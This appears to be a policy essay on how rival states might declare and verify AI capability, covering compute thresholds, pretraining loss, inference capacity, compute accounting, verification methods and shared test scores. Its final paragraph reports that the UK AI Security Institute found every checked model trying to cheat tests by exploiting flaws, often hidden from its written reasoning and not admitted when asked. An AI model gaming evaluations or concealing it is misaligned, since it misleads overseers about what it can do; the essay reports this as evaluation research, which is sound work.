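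*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for training compute as a measure. A developer can estimate it before a run starts, when there is no finished model to test. A cloud company can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Cheating is hard because a developer that cuts compute normally gets a weaker model. Training compute also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small companies.

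An inspector could calculate training compute in two ways. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Pretraining takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a model with 400 billion weights that learns from 15 trillion fragments needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). If a model uses only some of its weights for each fragment, only those count. The second uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For example, 30,000 H100s working at 40 percent of their top speed would take about 35 days to do that many operations. If the developer's account of the model and the data center's logs disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

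Negotiators who used training compute would start with a unit that officials on several sides already know. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the US government of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, report how they protected its weights and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. An early draft of a Chinese AI law also listed training compute among its criteria.

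But Heim and Koessler recommended compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer review. They called it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. A rival state reading a declaration would want to learn more from the compute figure than which models to review.

### What the total leaves out

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, so it hardly mattered how anyone counted the rest. Training after pretraining now yields much larger gains for the compute it uses. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model to reason using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining had taken, and the model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 10 to 71 percent. A declaration of training compute would have shown only an increase of about 20 percent.

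Existing rules and proposals also differ on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the scaling laws describe only that stage and developers repeat the later ones many times. The American order also counted later training. The AI Act counts both, plus the generation of synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another), which for Microsoft's phi-4 came to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 3 × 10^25 on later training and 2 × 10^25 on synthetic data. The total is then 0.8, 1.1 or 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on the method, and only the first is below a 10^26 threshold.

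Distillation is harder to fix with a definition. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance for 3 percent of the training compute, and the usual count excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A rival can still see where the student's ability came from if one state trains and declares both models. But if the teacher belongs to a company in another country, the student's government can honestly declare only the small amount of compute used to train the student.

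Epoch AI still sees some use for training compute as a measure. Developers decide roughly how much compute a model will use before training it, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers that spend the most.

### A threshold that loosens sixfold a year

Algorithmic efficiency weakens even a complete and accurate total. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, then after t years it takes

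compute needed = 10^26 / 6^t

The table converts this into the number of H100s that could finish the run in two months and the power they would draw, at about 1 MW per thousand chips.

| Years from now | Compute for the same capability (FLOP) | H100s for a two-month run | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 50,000 | 50 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 8,300 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,400 | 1.4 |

Within a year, the necessary site would shrink below about 10 MW, the smallest size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a data center. After two years, it would be small enough to use the same type of chillers as a hospital. An AI version of breakout time would shrink just as fast for any fixed number of chips.

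The sixfold figure is uncertain. If the gain is threefold a year, the same capability would still take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, four times the amount in the table. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique that makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only a tenth more efficient. If much of the yearly gain is like this, someone with 1,400 chips in two years won't match what 50,000 can do today, and the table overstates the danger from small sites.

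Even so, the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is already too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes later training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, though a reply there notes that "most" doesn't rule out the largest models having used more. If the United States had declared every model above the threshold in 2026, it could honestly have left out most of that year's models from one of its two leading developers.

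IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute it took to train Claude models. They did so even though many people study Anthropic closely and it sells its models to the public. A rival government would presumably estimate the compute behind a secret military model even less accurately, so it could not check a declared figure without access to the developer's records.

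Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which McCandlish expects to cover more of Anthropic's own models. With progress at sixfold a year, though, this tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months, so by autumn 2027 the new threshold would be as loose as the old one was in June 2026. A treaty could lower its threshold on a schedule, but each cut would require listing more models and searching for smaller sites.

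States could avoid the line by declaring the actual training compute of every model above some low floor. Rivals would then need to correct for efficiency. Unlike the fixed multiplier for Russian bombers, this correction grows every year and differs between developers. If two states each declare 5 × 10^25 FLOP but one has methods three times as efficient, the other would need 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to match its model. Heim and Koessler find this adjusted quantity, "effective compute", a better proxy than raw compute but much harder to measure. A state that disclosed its efficiency multiplier would also reveal how much a rival could gain by stealing its methods.

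### How loss works, and the case for limiting it

Pretraining loss avoids the efficiency problem because it describes the model itself. If a better method produces a better predictor, the loss falls, however little compute the method took. To measure it, a developer runs the model on a text that it has not seen, records the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next, and calculates

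loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of fragments and p₁ to p_N are those probabilities. Suppose a text has four fragments and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The loss is 0.80. A better model that gave them 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would have a loss of 0.53. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 2.2 and 1.7, so the first model was about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.2 equally likely options. "Log-perplexity", the term OpenAI prefers, is just the loss again.

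OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks pretraining loss tracks the main source of progress in AI. Prediction is mathematically equivalent to compression. A fragment to which the model assigned probability one half takes one bit to store, and a fragment to which it assigned probability one quarter takes two. To predict the next line of a proof or a program well, a model has to learn something about proofs and programs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the other techniques developers use mostly draw on intelligence that comes from training a good compressor.

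Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, possibly a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His proposal was addressed to companies, but governments could also declare loss to each other, with or without agreeing on a limit.

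OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found a sharp break in the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. States would need to report the loss of each large model as soon as pretraining ended, because a developer could cross the whole window between two annual exchanges.

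The researcher Toby Ord suspects that some of the apparent acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured it, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small. The older figures also may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into fragments.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

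Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and three objections. The most damaging for a declaration is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success.

To show the effect, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the index to put models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary, explains that it borrows a statistical method called item response theory. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

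score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

If s is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, a model 10 points higher scores 73 percent, and a model 20 points higher scores 88 percent. Software finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results together. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

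According to the companion page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version adds many private benchmarks, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the public ones. The table shows both sets of scores. The losses and Anthropic's scores come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, and the public scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
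|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's, which is about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but only the third-highest score, so a rival that used loss to decide which model to prepare for would have wrongly chosen GPT-4.5. Chance doesn't explain why it scores below o3, because Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two don't overlap.

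Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 26 points between the two models. The index shows progress speeding up in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared, but the break in OpenAI's loss comes in February 2026. A government that relied on loss alone would have noticed the change nearly two years late.

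Pretraining loss could still be useful to a rival. Lorica points out that it has held up as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and OpenAI's pretraining is now improving quickly again. But a state that declared a model's loss would also have to describe the later training, at least by giving the compute used for it, and a rival would still have to guess how much that training had added to the model's capability.

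### What a limit on loss would encourage

Kaplan also objects that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. Gerard Smith raised the same problem in 1969 when he warned about diverting the arms race into permitted channels. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger AIs despite the limit.

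The remaining objection is that a developer can change a model's loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme case. A model could be very capable without ever writing the letter Z. If it gave every Z in the test text a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler versions. To catch them, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether its loss dropped suspiciously fast. Even honest companies might disagree about what counts as gaming. For example, some might train a model to predict several fragments at once, which would change what its ordinary loss means.

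A limit also lets unused training methods accumulate. If a state stops at a loss of 0.70 while its researchers keep finding better ways to train, it could later break the agreement and improve its AI very quickly, or a rival could steal the methods. In the worst-case formula, r would grow while the declared number stayed the same. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods. They still favour the proposal as it stands, because they think a delay is worthwhile and that auditors would catch the worst cheating.

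A state has less reason to make its model look worse if the declaration doesn't come with a limit. But some states may then have a reason to make their models look better. This is easy if they know the test, because training on similar text lowers the loss without making the model generally better.

### What two states would need to share

For now, nobody can compare one company's loss with another's. OpenAI tests on its own code, which no other company has. Developers also split text differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split each word into many more fragments than OpenAI's do, which alone lowers their loss per fragment. Here is an invented example with a text of 1,000 words and 6,000 characters.

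| | Total loss over the text | Fragments | Loss per fragment | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,170 | 1,300 | 0.90 | 0.195 |
| Model B | 1,170 | 1,800 | 0.65 | 0.195 |

The models predict the text equally well, but model A appears to be at the level of GPT-4o and model B already past Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character instead of per fragment removes the difference. oaoage reports that Kaplan suggests comparing only the slopes of the companies' curves, but slopes have a milder form of the same problem. For an equal improvement, model B's loss per fragment would fall only 72 percent as much as model A's.

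Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set for the leading companies. Two hostile governments would need to be more careful. Each could supply half of the text, written after both models had finished pretraining so that neither could have been trained on it, and keep that half sealed until the test. They would have to agree on the mix of languages and computer code, because a model trained mostly on Chinese will predict Chinese better. They would also have to agree on how much preceding text the models are given, since more context makes prediction easier.

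The test has to use the model as it was at the end of pretraining, so each developer must have kept that version. The test could run in a data center that both governments trust. The software would report only the total loss, because a list of the model's probabilities for every fragment would give the other side material for distillation.

The inspectors would then need evidence that the model they tested is the ancestor of the one the state uses. The training records that Scher and Thiergart propose could supply it, but they would let foreigners see code and data. Pachocki hesitated to publish even OpenAI's 13 numbers because they help competitors, and a defence ministry would reveal much more. The ministry could also submit an older model and keep its best one out of the test.

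## Can states declare how much AI they run and what it is used for?

A model kept out of a test does no harm until someone runs it, and running it takes chips. Copying the weights takes almost no effort, but hardware limits how many copies a state can run at once. The number of running copies is therefore probably a better measure of what a rival fears than the number of files. A state could also declare what it uses its computing for, since a rival worries more about chips building the next model than chips answering shoppers' questions. AI companies have recently begun to publish such figures, and researchers have drafted rules for them, though for regulators and the public rather than a hostile government.

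### How many copies can run at once?

Models read and write text in fragments that engineers call tokens. The number of copies that can work at the same time is

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip / tokens per second per copy

For example, 100,000 chips that each produce 1,000 tokens a second can run 2 million copies of a model at 50 tokens a second each. If engineers get five times as many tokens from each chip, the same hardware can run 10 million copies, but the number of chips a state declares does not change.

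Such gains often come from software alone. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that this multiplies a system's total output by 1.6 to 2. New chips with faster memory help too. The growth rates in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* imply that the average H100-equivalent could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

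The number of copies also depends on how much each one has to read. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, running on the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold in the two main server designs by the end of 2025. Together, these chips could write 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. With 128,000 tokens to read, which is typical of an agent working through long files, they could write only 500 million. The figures in the table come from dividing these totals by the number of chips and assuming that each copy writes 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users accept.

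| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens per second per chip | Copies on 100,000 chips | Chips for 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 17 million | 60 |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 5 million | 200 |
| 128,000 | 150 | 420,000 | 2,400 |

A state could honestly declare either 17 million copies or 420,000 for the same hardware. Copies also differ in speed, and a count alone would not distinguish a million fast copies from a million slow ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older scenario, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing to run about a million copies of a superhuman AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

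A better unit would be total output, measured as the tokens per second that a state's chips can produce when running a named public model on requests of an agreed length. Inspectors could measure this on a sample of chips. But the state could run ordinary software during the test and hold back its best serving methods, so the result would show only the minimum the chips can produce.

A real case shows that a small amount of hardware can matter a great deal. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). A single agent would have had to run for a century to match that total. If the agents had been copies of Kimi K2.6, they would have needed between 60 and 2,400 chips. Even 2,400 chips would draw only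 about 5 MW, probably too little for satellites to find reliably. OpenAI's model presumably needs more chips. If it needed ten times as many, the upper figure would be 24,000 chips, or about 60,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 0.2 percent of the world's stock.

So a rival could know a state's total running capacity and still be surprised by what a tiny part of it did in four days. Knowing the number of agents wouldn't have helped much either, because 10,000 copies of a weaker model would probably have failed. A useful declaration would include both the running capacity and the best model the state can run on it.

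### What companies already publish about use

A state's capacity to run AI, like its total number of chips, limits how much it can do but doesn't show what it is doing. Some information about how the leading companies use their computing is public. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and running models for users. In 2024, R&D took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. A state that declared only its large training runs would therefore leave out most of the computing it uses to improve its next model.

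Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public shows a similar pattern in its spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers.

In September 2026 Anthropic went further and proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, three measurements that would help outsiders follow the speed of AI development: the share of AI research that AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the leading developers to slow down together,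 and that Anthropic argued computing could be important to such an effort because it is among the easiest inputs to verify.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D computing and AI-driven research took about 12 percent. If R&D took two-thirds of all Anthropic's computing, safety work would be about 4 percent of the total.

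One week's figures may also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That is a different company and a different measure, but if the AI-driven share of Anthropic's research grew at the same pace, it would have risen from 12 percent in July to 48 percent in September. At that pace, an annual declaration of the share would be useless to a rival.

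### An account for every chip-hour

Two months later, Dean and Larsen (2026) described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how a company could regularly produce figures like these and have someone check them. The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records who started the job, the type of chip, the hours used and, depending on the work, the model, the code and the data. If an AI agent started the job, the entry also points to that agent.

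The company then converts the hours on different chips into one unit and sorts the jobs, partly by hand and partly with AI. Capability work includes training stronger models, experiments on algorithms and data, and any model runs that support these. Chips that are switched off, held as spares or not yet in use count as idle. The table shows Dean and Larsen's example of a company now and after a deliberate slowdown.

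| Use of computing | At present (%) | After a slowdown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R&D on capabilities | 64 | 19 |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2 | 1 |
| Other customer use | 19 | 51 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The company would publish its account perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classed as harmless, chosen at random but with bigger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the computing classed as harmless had been misclassified, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent had been misclassified, the chance would be 45 percent. In either case, a reader would still have to recognise the project from its description.

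In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15 percent of computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by about a year. But a percentage can mislead a rival who doesn't know the total, so a state would need to declare the quantity of computing as well as the shares. In the table, capability work falls from 66 percent of the company's computing to 20 percent. If the company's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold in a year, as the world's stock has been doing, 20 percent of the new stock would equal 66 percent of the old one, and capability work would have as much computing as before.

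### What counts as capability research?

Capabilities work is hard to separate from other AI work because much safety work also makes models more useful, and a tool built for customers can speed up research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start with two requirements for the definition. Cutting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabel or adjust their projects to fall outside the definition, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project.

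Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all these conditions. Westover and Sheffield reject that because companies would have no computing left for safety research, and because outside access to models spreads knowledge of what they can do. Instead, they try to exempt some work without losing much robustness. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds AI up, and they ignore projects that use little computing.

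Overcounting makes sense for a limit, since its main drawback is the loss of some safety research. But in a declaration between rivals, a state that counts every doubtful project will also look more aggressive than it is. If two states resolve doubtful cases differently, the more scrupulous one will appear to be racing. Both would have to publish their rules and probably classify the same sample projects, so that each could see how strict the other was.

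The exemption for small projects also seems riskier between states. A good idea about training may improve every later run but take so little computing to find that an account of computing would miss it.

The other weakness is that the organisation under scrutiny keeps the records. It can omit computing or misclassify it, and staff under pressure may do this even if no senior leaders planned to deceive. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

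### How a rival could check

Outsiders can already estimate some companies' total computing capacity without seeing their records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the electrical power the company disclosed. A separate calculation from its spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million. For Google DeepMind the range is much wider, from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among uses. These declarations would reveal that division by use, which outsiders can estimate least well.

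*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker of the American research institute RAND and colleagues, divides verification into separate goals. For declared computing, a rival has to confirm that the models and their outputs came from the work the state describes, and that the models, data and code have the properties the state claims. The rival also has to rule out undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centers.

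Accounting for a known site means comparing the chip-hours it had available with those in its logs. A site with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If its logs show 30 million hours of work and 2 million idle, 1.6 million are unaccounted for, equivalent to about 4,800 chips running the whole time. Because the logs could be false, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers.

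| Layer | What it provides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A log, made by the chip, of what it ran | Chips may be insecure, and states may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that pass between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | A measure of how hard the chips worked | Needs a trusted cluster to rerun samples of the work |
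| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of violations from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Spying and intercepted signals | Other states can't easily confirm the findings |

In several of these layers, a trusted cluster takes a job from the log, reruns part of it and compares the results. But a model can give slightly different outputs for the same input when it runs on different machines or alongside different users' requests, so inspectors need a way to distinguish these differences from signs of a false record.

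Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that combining layers would protect against the failure of one. The technical layers, which rely on chips, taps and sensors, are not ready, and a determined state could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. States could start the people-based layers, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, with little preparation. These should work best against a large deception that needs many accomplices, and less well in a country where informants have good reason to fear the state.

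The paper also covers only large uses of computing, which it defines as thousands of chips for several months. OpenAI's 88-hour effort on Navier–Stokes would be far too short to count. Training the model its agents used would probably count, so a rival might learn that a strong model existed but not what ten thousand copies did one week in September.

Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about timing in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They assessed whether states could verify several types of agreement immediately and after five years of serious effort. They conclude that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years. For rules on weapons that use AI, they rate verification as "very limited" now and "limited" after five years, because a drone carries its chips with it and no army wants a rival to examine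 them. A declaration of use could therefore eventually cover an army's data centers but not the models that run on its weapons.

Harack and colleagues answered "yes" even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work. In one scheme they describe, special-purpose devices in each data center would record evidence of what the chips did. A separate data center that both sides have verified would check that evidence and reveal only whether the state had kept the rules.

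Work on the hardware has started, but at a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that uses network taps to recompute the work of a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds this equipment, so it has an interest in its success. Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the failures as well. A large data center has thousands of racks, and a serious five-year effort would have to start with far more than these pilots.

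### From companies to states

A national account would have to cover many more organisations than a single company's account does. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Cloud customers, smaller developers, advertising systems and others used the rest. A government would need logs from all the large operators, and rules to stop two companies from reporting the same work. For example, cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's estimate for a developer can change by 10 to 25 percent depending on whether it includes that computing.

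Errors also grow with the total. If Dean and Larsen's 6 percent refers to all of an organisation's computing, it would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. For the United States, with roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, it would be nearly 2 million, enough for more than thirty training runs of 10^26 FLOP in two months. A regulator could accept that percentage error at one company, but a rival state might not accept it for a whole country.

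The categories would also have to change. Dean and Larsen want to slow capability research, so their accounts treat customer use as reassuring. But an army that rented a company's model to plan cyberattacks would be counted as a customer. A rival state would want use by armed forces and intelligence agencies listed separately, which is the figure a government would least like to publish. Some customers already have terms that stop the AI company from keeping their text, so its logs record how much they used a model but not what for. Military customers would presumably insist on terms at least that strict.

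Penalties for false figures would also be weaker for states than for companies. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their accounts somewhere that carries legal liability, such as their financial statements, because executives and directors would then want to be sure the figures were right. No court can impose that liability on a government. A state caught lying to a rival might lose the agreement and the rival's own declarations, but that may matter little to a state that was already planning to leave.

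Secrecy limits even friendly inspections. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which judged how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who saw all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. A defence ministry would let a rival's inspectors see far less, and the rival would be less willing to accept conclusions without the evidence.

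Domestic rules may still be a good place to start. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* for slowing American companies could also work internationally with some changes. Companies that already keep such logs would give their government something to declare. States could also begin with narrower claims than a full account, such as one of Amodo's examples, that a given set of chips only runs models and does no training. An inspector would have less to check, although a site that only runs models can still produce training data for another site.

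A government could limit such claims to its commercial data centers and refuse to account for its military ones. Its rival could then apply Westover and Sheffield's rule for doubtful cases and treat all the unexplained computing as capability research. If the military sites were small, that might be a tolerable worst case. If they were large, the government would have to decide whether secrecy was worth alarming its rival.

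## Can test results be exchanged instead of counts?

A rival that can't see what an army's computers are doing could still learn a lot from how well the army's models do on tests. Chips and pretraining loss are only proxies for ability, while a test can measure directly whether a model can break into a network. *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, from the American think tank CSIS, proposes shared tests of military AI as a confidence-building measure, which could confirm, for example, that AI used to warn of a nuclear attack works as it should. Early warning is an easy case, because each side is safer if the other's system scores well. Hacking is harder, because a high score would alarm the rival and a low score might be false.

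### What a declared score has to include

In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published test results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The model scored 32 percent on one set of hacking challenges. A rival could do little with that number without the details in the table (CAISI 2026).

| Item | CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Why a rival needs it |
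|---|---|---|
| Model version | V4 Pro at its maximum reasoning setting | Another version or setting could score very differently |
| Task set | 285 difficult hacking challenges | Easier tasks give higher scores |
| Scaffolding | A basic agent that comes with the test software | Better tools can raise the score |
| Computing allowed | 1 million tokens, weighted by type | A model that runs out of tokens fails |
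| Scorer | A program that checks for a hidden string | A lenient grader can raise the score |

CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, tend to be lower than other testers'. It thinks differences in instructions, scaffolding and token limits probably explain this. So two states that declared results on the same tasks would also have to agree on everything else in the table. Even the 32 percent is partly an estimate, since CAISI ran only some of the challenges and estimated the rest statistically.

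### Why a score is a lower bound

A test result shows only the minimum a model can do, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better tools, more computing power or another attempt. To be reassured, a rival needs to know the maximum, as it roughly does when a verified count of tanks shows the most an army can field.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much test results can understate a model's ability when computing is limited. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five sets of tasks, covering command-line work, software engineering, advanced mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Every model had the same simple scaffolding and attempted each task in five separate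 runs under each condition. The limits were 5 to 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times what testers usually allow. When the text of a run grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs the software told it whether each one was right.

The researchers added data from two hacking tests, which together covered ten models. One is a set of 71 short challenges, each with a limit of 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models could use up to 100 million tokens on it.

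AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent on the software tasks. On the expert-knowledge test, where the limit was 5 million, the gain was about 22 percent. Models solved around 8 percent of AISI's short hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. On the medical test, computing beyond the usual limit didn't help.

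AISI also expresses hacking ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. A state could honestly declare either figure. Longer tasks generally take more tokens, so a low limit first cuts off the longest tasks, which are likely to worry a rival most.

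A low token limit also hides some of the growth. With 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. With 50 million, it found that the trend for models from the past year was about 60 percent steeper. If the earlier estimate were steepened by the same amount, horizons would double roughly every three months. They would then grow about seventeenfold in a year instead of sixfold, so a rival that relied on yearly declarations at a low limit would prepare for much too little growth.

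These experiments probably still understate what a well-funded state could get from the same models. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work on any task, whereas a military team would adapt its tools to the job. On the other hand, telling a model whether its answer is right gives it help it often won't have in practice. That help is realistic for hacking, because an attacker usually knows whether an attack has worked, but less so for research, where nobody has the answer yet.

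A score can also overstate a model's ability. AISI has begun checking whether models cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, and it found attempts by every model it checked. The cheating often didn't appear in the models' written reasoning, and asking the models about it didn't reliably reveal it. So a success proves ability only if the testers have looked at how the model achieved it.

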